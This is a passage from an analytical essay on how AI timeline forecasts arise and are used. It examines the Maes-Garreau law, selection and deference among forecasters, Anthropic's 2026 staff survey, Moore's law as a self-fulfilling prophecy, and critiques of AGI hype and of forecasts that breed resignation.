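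Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, turned the idea into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), naming it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. This is weak support, since half is not "most" and 100 is a generous lifespan. Kelly's explanation was that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, so they set their predictions in a future they can picture, which doesn't require them to fear death.

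Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger collection to test whether people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die, and they calculated the gap between that year and the predicted one. If the idea were right, most of the gaps should be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the predictor's estimated death, before or after.

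This test is stricter than Kelly's law, which covers any date before the predictor's death. Sotala separately checked the looser version, assuming a lifespan of 80, and found that 31 of 65 predictions, again about half, had AI arriving within the predictor's lifetime.

AI Impacts later cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years, and by making other edits. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a predictor's age and the number of years they predicted until AI. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years, a 60-year-old would say 20, and the correlation would be −1.

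AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might still hold for copying minds into computers, which could save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would. It treats the result for human-level AI as evidence against wishful thinking in general, and proposes also testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. Several of today's most prominent forecasters don't fit that pattern. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and want governments and companies to prevent it. These forecasters are clearly not choosing the dates they would like, though fear can distort a forecast too.

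Forecasts as near as theirs can't test Kelly's law, because almost everyone can expect to live until 2030.

### About twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). One explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years lets researchers take credit for working on something important, with little risk of being proved wrong before they retire.

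Bostrom made a similar remark in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that two decades suits people who predict radical change because it is near enough to seem relevant and far enough away that the necessary breakthroughs could have happened by then. He added that it may also be about as long as the typical forecaster has left in their career.

The comparison between experts and other people was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good all appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again, grouping people by their work.

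| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. The pattern is much stronger for AGI researchers and futurists than for other AI researchers, but all the groups are small, with only about 13 predictions in the AGI group.

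If the predicted date keeps receding, old and new predictions should be about equally far ahead. AI Impacts found this pattern in the cleaned data when it compared predictions from before and after 2000. Surveys fit the pattern less well. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, also from AI Impacts, ranks the median answer in Michie's 1972 survey, fifty years, as the third most distant of eleven surveys. However, Michie seems to have offered no options between twenty and fifty years.

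The boldest forecasts of 2026 don't fit Bostrom's remark. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that people working with AI would make a Nobel-worthy discovery within a year. He also suggested that AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). Clark, Hassabis and Kokotajlo will probably all still be working when their dates arrive, so they have given up the protection of a twenty-year forecast. They still have some protection, because Clark said only that AI *could* have this ability, and anyone whose median is 2027 also gives about a 50% chance of a later date.

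Slower forecasts do fall at the convenient distance. In December 2024 the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put HLMI 18 years away, and in 2026 the LEAP experts put AGI 24 years away. But survey respondents have little to gain from choosing a convenient date, because nobody publishes their names with their answers. The AI Impacts date was 45 years away in 2016, and convenience can't explain why it moved so much closer in eight years.

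### Who joins the field and who pays them

A field's forecasts can skew early even if everyone in it is honest. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that this happens when only the people most optimistic about a field enter it. Suppose five equally well-informed students estimate that AGI is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years away. Their average estimate is 30 years. If only the first two think AGI is close enough to be worth a career, and so enter the field, the average within the field is 15 years.

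People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. For both reasons, AI Impacts expects AGI researchers to be too optimistic, but it says they probably have the most relevant knowledge. Either their optimism or their knowledge could explain the 18-year gap in the table between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

Public forecasters are also self-selected. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. It had expected a difference because people with exciting views or strong agendas are more likely to volunteer predictions. The comparison is rough, and about half of the surveys showed no clear difference.

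People who work at AI companies also have a financial interest in forecasts of fast progress, since their employers benefit when customers and investors expect products to improve quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff and, through the polling company Morning Consult, 10,980 US adults, asking both groups mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports most of the results below, and the averages come from NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

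| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the job they do now | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

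Anthropic's staff see things that other people don't. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Staff also have bigger budgets for AI and often try models before their release. Inside knowledge can matter a great deal. For example, METR needed the scores of unreleased models to detect how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

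According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers concluded that staff and the public differ in their experience of AI but probably not in their theories of the labour market. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This is good evidence that the two groups reason alike about jobs, but it doesn't explain why staff expect so much more from AI.

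Selection and self-interest would produce the same gap. People who expected rapid progress were more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who stopped believing in it were more likely to leave. Employees also stand to gain if the company succeeds, and they work with people who share their expectations.

The differences among Americans don't settle the matter either. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that the survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans, 56% of those who regularly used AI at work thought AI would be able to do at least seven of the tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Among Anthropic's staff, the figure was 96%. Using AI may raise people's expectations, but people with high expectations are also more likely to use it.

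Differences in occupation explain some of the gap, because far more Americans do manual or service work. Americans in computing, engineering and science who used AI regularly expected, on average, that AI would be able to do 40% of their work. Comparing staff with this group reduces the gap from 47 percentage points to 35. Inside knowledge, selection and self-interest could each account for much of the rest.

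TecnoAndroid reasonably objects that if inside knowledge from access to better models explained the gap, staff should also have rated present AI more highly. About a quarter of each group thought that existing AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But staff may know more about how fast AI is improving than about what it can do now. Someone who has tried each new model as it was built could agree with the public about the latest one and still have better grounds for expecting the next to be much stronger. However, an optimist with no special knowledge would give the same answers.

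Anthropic could learn more by asking people for their forecast dates when they apply and again a year after they start. If the dates were already early at the first interview, selection would be the likely cause. If they became earlier afterwards, something about working there would have to be the cause, which could be evidence, self-interest or the influence of colleagues. Comparing staff with outside evaluators who had seen the same models would help separate those three.

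Public opinion can also shift even when people's jobs stay the same. When Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question in September, 44% of 7,613 adults expected such a discovery to be possible by 2030, up five percentage points from August.

### Deference in a small community

Many people who work on AI risk belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In 2025, critics on the movement's online forum argued that its belief in AGI by about 2030 was mainly a sociological phenomenon. They said members had been ready to believe in near dates since Kurzweil's 1999 book, ignored or attacked people who disagreed, and encouraged one another with earlier and earlier dates.

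Deference can make one person's analysis look like a consensus. Suppose one forecaster has studied the question closely and gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. Nine colleagues would each say 20% on their own evidence, but they give the forecaster's view three-quarters of the weight, so each says 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. A poll of all ten averages 51%, compared with 24% if nobody had deferred. The colleagues may be right to defer if the forecaster knows more. But it would be a mistake to count the poll as ten independent opinions, or for the forecaster to treat it as confirmation of the original estimate.

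Forecasters in this community probably do influence one another's dates to some extent. Lifland helps to lead Samotsvety, worked on *AI 2027* and contributes to the AI Futures Model, so the forecasts published under these three names share a forecaster. Kokotajlo has openly adjusted one of his inputs in deference to Lifland and another researcher. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions reinforce the community's shared ideas. The study identifies ways for a date to spread but doesn't measure how much earlier the dates are as a result.

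The critics also argued that the evidence for AGI by 2030 was weaker in 2025 than in 2015, because a lot can happen in fifteen years and less than five remained. One reply was that this is the wrong comparison, and that the evidence for AGI within five years was far stronger in 2025 than in 2015.

The reply explains why more people now expect AGI within a few years, but the critics were asking whether someone who already expected it in 2030 should have become more or less confident. That person should lose confidence over time only if AI has progressed less than they expected. Since almost everyone has underestimated recent progress, the critics' argument looks much weaker at the end of 2026 than it did when they made it.

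Another reply was that other people had changed their minds too. The AI Impacts respondents and the Metaculus forecasters both moved their dates much earlier after 2022, and most of the AI Impacts respondents have no connection with effective altruism. This suggests that new evidence caused much of the shift, but it doesn't explain why the AI Futures Project's dates are still so much earlier than those of most AI researchers.

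The claim about smaller and smaller numbers doesn't fit the record very well. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both become famous for predicting that AGI would arrive soon, but during 2025 both moved their median dates later. They also continued to disagree with each other.

Social pressure may have more effect on who stays in the community. One member recalled that in 2015 someone who cared about global poverty and rarely thought about AGI could have run a university group or spoken for the movement in public. By 2025, the member thought, giving AGI so little thought needed much more justification because expert opinion had shifted. Even if the new norm began as a sensible response to evidence, it gives doubters a reason to keep quiet or leave, which makes the remaining members look more united than the evidence warrants.

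### What sceptics have at stake

Hopes and reputations could also influence people who expect AGI to take decades. According to IT之家, most of Anthropic's staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, so anyone worried about their job has good reason to hope the staff are wrong. A commentator known for doubting AI would also find it embarrassing to change sides.

A very distant date is even safer for a forecaster than one twenty years away. In Armstrong's recount, half of the predictions by "others" were more than 75 years ahead, and few of those people will live to see their dates pass without AI. AI could still arrive early and prove them wrong, but sceptics could then make the definition harder to meet and say the machine wasn't really intelligent. The critics on the forum predicted that believers would also avoid admitting defeat, by relabelling whatever existed in 2030 as AGI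 or moving the date back.

Selection affects sceptics as well. Somebody who thinks AGI is a century away will rarely spend years studying when it will arrive, so the sceptics who do write about timelines may be unusually sure of themselves or unusually annoyed by the other side. Sceptics also defer to others. A forum post from April 2025 argued against AGI by 2030 partly because most AI experts and superforecasters expected it much later. Superforecasters later turned out to be among the groups that had underestimated AI progress the most.

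The financial stakes are less even, because AI companies have far more money staked on rapid progress than anyone is likely to have staked on slow progress. But that doesn't excuse sceptics from making forecasts that people can check. The same post made one, predicting that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030.

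## How timeline forecasts are used to motivate

Publishing a forecast can change what other people do, whatever the forecaster's reasons for choosing the date. An early date may persuade investors to buy chips, students to change careers or governments to draft laws, and some critics think this is the purpose of timelines. Their arguments draw on the sociology of expectations, the study of how claims about future technology affect investment, people's choices and policy in the present.

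### Promises that become requirements

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people turn promises about a technology into requirements. He studied this at three scales. At the chemicals company AKZO, expectations shaped the agenda of a research project and protected it. A community formed around membrane technology to pursue something that might one day work. His largest example was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

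Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, describe how a promise can help to bring about its own success. Together with the history of Moore's law, told below, this work suggests three steps:

1. A researcher or company promises a technology before anyone has shown that it works. The promise attracts money, staff and public approval, which make success more likely.
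2. Other people start to plan around the promise. The researchers now have to deliver, and rivals have to join in or risk falling behind.
3. If the technology is late, its supporters revise the promise instead of dropping it, because too many people depend on it.

*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has demonstrated its value but investors have to keep funding it. A date makes the promise more useful to investors. Venture capital funds usually have to return their investors' money after about ten years, so a forecast of AGI by 2030 could interest them when a forecast of AGI by 2060 could not.

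### Moore's law as a shared schedule

Moore's law is the best-known forecast to have helped fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled every year for the previous few years. He projected that it would keep doubling for another ten years, from about 60 to about 65,000.

In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview for Scientific American, Gibbs asked Moore whether he had believed that the trend he forecast would last. Moore answered that he'd had no real feeling for the forecast's precision, and that precision hadn't mattered because he was only trying to sell the idea that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. The forecast proved more accurate than he had imagined possible.

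By 1997 Moore thought his law had become, in one respect, "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip makers knew they had to keep pace with it to remain competitive, so they spent whatever that required. Intel spent about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, roughly a tenth of the industry's total.

Moore's law spurred competition, but it also gave chipmakers and their suppliers a shared schedule. Intel couldn't make denser chips unless other companies had the materials and machines ready in time, and a supplier that got ready years too early would have nobody to sell to. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, found that Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily throughout the industry to solve this problem. They also created national and later international "roadmaps" that set the direction and pace of improvement. Lécuyer credits the roadmaps with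 helping Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

The schedule helped Intel's rivals too. Memory chips went from 1 megabit to 4, 16 and then 64, and Moore thought Japanese companies became formidable once they noticed the pattern and could plan for the next step. He told Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that for a long time he couldn't bring himself to say "Moore's law". He grew more comfortable with the term as the law came to "almost" drive the industry instead of just recording its progress.

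Moore's law also shows how people renew a forecast. In 1975 Moore said that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two, which reduces the increase over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. Journalists later settled on 18 months, which gives about 100-fold, though Moore said he had never predicted that figure. Mollick (2006) argues that the law looks so accurate because it is several laws that replaced one another. By the early 1980s the industry had changed the data as well, plotting memory chips, which packed in more components, and leaving out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the line.

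Even the 1975 revision was partly wrong. Moore expected the slowdown by about 1980, after a new type of memory had used up most of the remaining gains from clever circuit design. That memory failed because background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. His new doubling time was right, but chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts two answers to the question of how much of the progress would have happened without the forecast. Kevin Kelly, who also named the Maes-Garreau law, thinks the regularity comes from the materials, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps little to slow it down. The historian David Brock thinks the law resembles an act of Congress, in that the leading companies agreed to maintain it because it helped them coordinate. van Gerven (2023), in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)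 saw the future*, asks the same question of Moore himself. The forecast can't have caused the doubling Moore plotted in 1965, since that had already happened. But the roadmaps and Moore's own account are good evidence that it affected the timing of later chips.

A date for AGI is much less useful as a schedule than Moore's law was. A maker of lenses or chemicals could use Moore's law to estimate roughly what its customers would need and when, but it can't plan that way from "AGI by 2028" because nobody knows what AGI still requires. Forecasts of how much computing power AI companies will buy are closer to Moore's law, since chip makers and electricity companies can use them to plan how much to build. A date for AGI has to work less directly, by making people willing to pay for that computing power.

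Even when companies agree to pursue a forecast, they cannot overcome physical limits. In 2015 Moore expected his law to end within about a decade, because chip components were approaching the size of atoms.

### What AI companies promise

Three works apply similar ideas to AI companies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines how promises about AGI keep attracting money. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, asks who benefits from talk of AGI.

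| Work | Texts | Method | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett | Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000), both from autumn 2024 | Close reading of the rhetoric | Both men present AGI as inevitable and their companies as indispensable, largely because of the position those companies occupy |
| Belsunces Gonçalves | Statements and documents from prominent promoters of AGI | Theory, with quotations sorted into nine kinds of uncertainty | Grand, vague promises hold investors' attention because nobody can check them yet |
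| AI Now Institute | Company statements, news reports, surveys and policy documents | Argument from examples | The prospect of AGI overrides objections to what AI costs people now |

All three interpret what people say, and none measures whether investors, officials or the public behaved differently after hearing a forecast. Barkett states that studying the audience would require other methods.

Barkett finds four habits in both essays. Both writers distance themselves from prophecy but still make prophecies, describe AGI as the next stage of history, admit to risks without letting them change the conclusion, and leave out their companies' commercial interests. The first habit is clearest in Amodei's essay, where he says he dislikes leaders who talk as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the end of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.

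Barkett concludes that the companies' situation pushes their leaders toward this kind of writing, whatever their personalities. Two essays are very little evidence for that. Barkett picked two texts in which company heads describe the good that AI could do, so both were likely to be hopeful. The essays also appeared within weeks of each other, and Barkett accepts that imitation may explain some of the resemblance. Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next, and that comparison would help.

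The method can also make it hard for an author to seem honest, because it treats a confident claim as prophecy and a cautious one as a way of gaining trust. Barkett does offer a way to test a caveat, by checking whether it narrows the claims that follow. The opening of Amodei's essay arguably fails this test. But he later lists things that intelligence can't speed up much, such as slow experiments and missing data, and uses them to explain why he expects biology to move ten times faster rather than a hundred. Although he says he could be persuaded of more, this caveat does seem to narrow his forecast.

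Belsunces Gonçalves says more about dates, and claims that they often shift with funding cycles and competition. The paper doesn't compare any dates with funding rounds. It lists several predictions instead:

- In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.
- In September 2024 Altman said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.
- In October 2024 Amodei said that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.
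- In June 2025 Hassabis said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

These forecasts come from four people and cover at least two milestones, so the differences between them don't show that anyone changed their date. Legg's forecast is the oldest, and it is nearly the same as the current one from Hassabis, his fellow co-founder.

The claim about funding would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could collect every dated forecast by each company head, check whether the predicted dates move earlier just before the company raises money, and compare them with forecasts by people with no financial stake. In 2023, Metaculus forecasters moved their date much earlier, so a company head who did the same may simply have been reacting to the same news.

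There is better evidence that promises of AGI can accompany large investments. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, with AGI research as an explicit aim. Belsunces Gonçalves describes this as the largest funding round by a private technology company up to then. But investors were also buying a share of a fast-growing business, so it is hard to tell how much of the investment depended on AGI and how much on demand for its existing products.

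Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them in the present. The term fits Hassabis's remark that people might one day colonise the galaxy, but it fits forecasts with nearer dates much less well. Three thousand days after Altman's essay will be December 2032, and anyone who predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will soon have to explain themselves if it doesn't arrive.

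The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will solve everything, building it comes before any other goal, and any harm done along the way is justified. The institute's best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change. On this reasoning, building more data centres is the best hope, because AGI might find the solution.

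Schmidt's argument depends heavily on AGI arriving soon, though the institute doesn't say so. If AGI were fifty years away, it couldn't justify this decade's emissions, because the damage would come long before the remedy. Someone who expects AGI later could therefore reject his conclusion while accepting everything else he says.

Schmidt's remarks show that influential people make the argument, but not that it persuades anyone. The institute also points to the US government's support for AI companies under both Biden and Trump. Belief that AGI is near may have contributed to that support, but so may rivalry with China and hopes of economic growth, and the institute's examples don't show how much each mattered.

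The promise of AI attracted public money in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in the field. According to the institute, hopes for new weapons and fear of Japanese competition drove the spending, and the programme failed even by its own standards. Unlike the chip makers, its managers had no reliable trend to plan around.

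Governments can also reach the second step, where promises turn into requirements. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes an earlier study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that this creates a "lock-in", because governments then need a return on their investments and have to keep their promises.

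### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Some critics think these forecasts borrow their appeal from religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made this case in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* by comparing popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to enter the new world in better bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's version, people would do this by copying their minds into machines. Geraci also argued that such promises win prestige and funding for research.

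In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan extends the comparison to people who fear AI. He likens their early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology because it was brilliant and intricate but cut off from the AI that engineers were building. He grants that it clarified questions about control and long-term risk that later became useful.

The comparison with religious prophecy helps explain why a date for superintelligence can move people more than a date for cheaper batteries. It implies that they are living at the most important moment in history and may have a part to play. The comparison explains the dates themselves much less well. Moravec based his on an estimate of the brain's computing power and a trend in chip prices, and a critic has to find the mistake in those numbers whether or not the story around them resembles the Book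 of Revelation. Today's forecasters also grade their own predictions, which prophets rarely do. The *AI 2027* team, for example, reported that events were running behind its predictions.

### Warnings meant to be heard

Hassabis has come closest to admitting that he uses urgency as a tool. Tom's Guide reported his remark about wanting governments and others to take AI more seriously, but the remark concerns only his tone. He could sincerely expect AGI in 2028 or 2029 and still choose dramatic words so that finance ministers would listen. His date moved earlier during 2026, but so did those of Metaculus and the AI Futures Project.

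In the essay that Barkett studied, Amodei explained that he and Anthropic had mostly talked about risks because they wanted to "maximize leverage", and because AI companies that dwell on the benefits can sound like propagandists. These reasons explain how he chose what to talk about, but they aren't evidence of whether he exaggerates when he talks about it.

The AI Futures Project's position is harder to interpret, because its members said in *AI 2027* that they were not urging any course of action, but published their November 2026 forecast with a call for a halt. Anyone who came to believe the forecast might well call for a halt, so the combination is no evidence of bad faith, though someone who already wanted a halt would also find an early date convenient. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, which counts somewhat in the group's favour because a campaigner would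 have preferred to keep the earlier dates.

Forecasters can be tempted to exaggerate when officials act only on things they think will probably happen. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a dangerous AI by 2028, and that preparing for it would cost $1 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%, so a 20% chance should be enough to justify it. But these officials wouldn't act on a 20% chance, so the forecaster can get them to make the right decision by saying 60%.

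If nothing has happened by the end of 2028, the officials will be slower to believe the next warning, which may be accurate. Forecasters who expect to need the officials' trust again therefore have a reason to be honest, but that reason is much weaker for those who think the danger is almost here and there won't be a next time.

Warnings about AI can also motivate people to build it faster. A warning that AI could soon overpower humanity implies that it will soon be extremely powerful, which companies would like their investors to believe. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk has sped up the industry as much as anything else has, partly by encouraging the idea of a race that the United States must win against China. O'Sullivan sees the same logic inside the companies, each of which can justify hurrying by pointing to a less careful rival. An early forecast date strengthens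 this reasoning, because someone who fears the technology but expects it to be built within three years regardless may decide that the safest course is to build it first.

Pessimistic stories about AI have also done well in the media. Audétat (2022) asks why in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, which treats promises as part of innovation itself. Someone who publishes an early date for AI's arrival as a warning has little control over who reads it.

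### The charge of distraction from present harms

O'Sullivan complains mainly that distant dangers draw attention away from people AI is harming now. He mentions software that dictates warehouse workers' every movement, automated surveillance, and the trauma content moderators suffer from the material they have to watch. He argues that while politicians debate whether a future AI might exterminate humanity, they neglect problems they could solve with ordinary laws.

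He also thinks that warnings give power to the people who issue them. By describing a terrible danger that only experts understand, company heads such as Altman can present themselves as reluctant but indispensable guardians. O'Sullivan says the usual dates help, because forecasters have long put AGI five to twenty years away, near enough to justify enormous investment but far enough off to delay being held to account. This describes many older forecasts fairly well, but the earliest dates in recent forecasts leave little room for such delay.

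O'Sullivan's evidence comes mostly from government policy, and it is mixed. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but placed its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. These examples suggest that officials took future dangers seriously, but they don't show that officials would otherwise have done more for warehouse workers. The order is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the companies use such warnings to keep regulation to a minimum, since it required them to share technical information with the government.

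People have interpreted the European Union's AI Act in opposite ways. O'Sullivan grants that it tries to regulate present harms, but sees its section on risks from the most general models as a sign of misplaced attention. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite it as a success for critics of AI's present harms, because it concentrates on those harms rather than on speculative dangers. The Act covers both kinds of harm, which is some evidence that legislators don't have to choose between them.

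Those critics compete for attention too. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one manifesto from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt or strictly control the development of superintelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen wants governments to leave AI alone. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants marginalised communities to have the power to reject harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp's story narrows the range of policies people consider. Like Barkett, they interpret texts and don't measure effects on policy.

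One reply to O'Sullivan is that sincere people also raise alarms. A doctor who warns that a tumour will spread within a year wants the patient to agree to surgery and gains some authority from the warning, but may still be right about the tumour. O'Sullivan's account best fits people who build what they warn against. It fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Futures Project much less well, because they are asking AI companies to stop, which would hardly suit the companies' investors.

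Another reply is that worrying about AI's future risks may not make people worry less about its present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

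This is the most direct evidence on either side, and it counts against the idea that alarming forecasts crowd out the public's other worries. It doesn't settle what happens in parliaments or universities, where time and money are limited. Even there, a smaller share of time or money for present harms need not mean a smaller amount. Suppose legislators spend ten days a year on AI, eight of them on present harms. If alarm about superintelligence raises the total to sixteen days, nine of them on present harms, the share falls from 80% to 56%, but legislators spend one more day on present harms.

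Competition is most likely in research. O'Sullivan argues that wealthy donors have made superintelligence an attractive career for young researchers, and someone who spends a year on it can't spend that year studying software used in warehouses. Grant records and researchers' career histories could help show whether those donors drew people away from work on present harms or brought new people into the field.

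## How timeline forecasts can produce resignation

Forecasts can also discourage people from acting. Someone who expects superhuman AI within two years may decide it is too late to change anything. A company or government with the same expectation may decide that holding back is pointless because a rival will build the technology anyway. Someone who expects it in fifty years may see no reason to prepare yet. Critics have explained in some detail how these effects could occur, but have done little to measure them.

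### Near dates and the feeling that nothing can be changed

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* reproduces her post and a long conversation in which she develops the objection. Her reasoning is roughly this:

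1. The forecasters stress their research and credentials, and they tell one smooth, detailed story.
2. Readers who haven't thought much about AI conclude that the story is more or less bound to happen. The forecasters say that they hope it won't, but only in a footnote.
3. The story draws little attention to the points where somebody could change its course, so readers come to feel that the future happens to them.
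4. People who feel this way don't act, which makes the bad outcome more likely.

Huang would have preferred a report on what drives AI progress and how people could redirect it, or a story with many branches showing where each decision leads. *AI 2027* has one such branch, where a committee decides by a vote or two whether to slow down. She found this bleak because it leaves humanity's fate to a couple of people.

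The forecasters' explanations partly support the second step. In a reply to critics, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. The story leaves out all three because each is unlikely, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* (Sun, 2025) that some readers had taken the story as a statement of what would happen, though he thought most hadn't.

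There is less evidence for the last two steps. Huang offers one anecdote, about a friend in AI safety who found the scenario "really depressing" and felt discouraged. Her interviewer brings up the theory that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election partly because confident forecasts kept her supporters at home, but admits that nobody can prove it. Experiments on elections offer somewhat better support. In 2020 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported that forecasts giving a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. But people who expect their own side to win may stay at home out of complacency rather than despair.

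Huang reports that Kokotajlo replied to her post, saying he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that the scenario would have that much influence. He said policy recommendations would come later and would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence. Huang found this reasonable but thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the forecast and the recommendations together. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, which supports her view of its reach.

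Kokotajlo took the danger more seriously when he spoke to Sun. He said it kept him up at night a bit to think that AI companies might put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, or cite it as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he argued that the companies would find some other justification without it, and that the public needed to know where AI was heading. He compared himself to a passenger who sees that the bus is heading for a cliff. He thought it would be silly to keep quiet in case the driver hit the accelerator, when the best hope is to get the driver to brake.

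The analogy works if the passengers can reach the driver. Kokotajlo expects people who see the danger to steer away from it, while Huang expects them to feel helpless unless the forecast gives them something to do. Researchers could test this by giving readers the scenario with or without a list of actions and comparing how many in each group later write to their representatives. The AI Futures Project has since moved closer to what Huang wanted by including a call for a halt with its November 2026 forecast.

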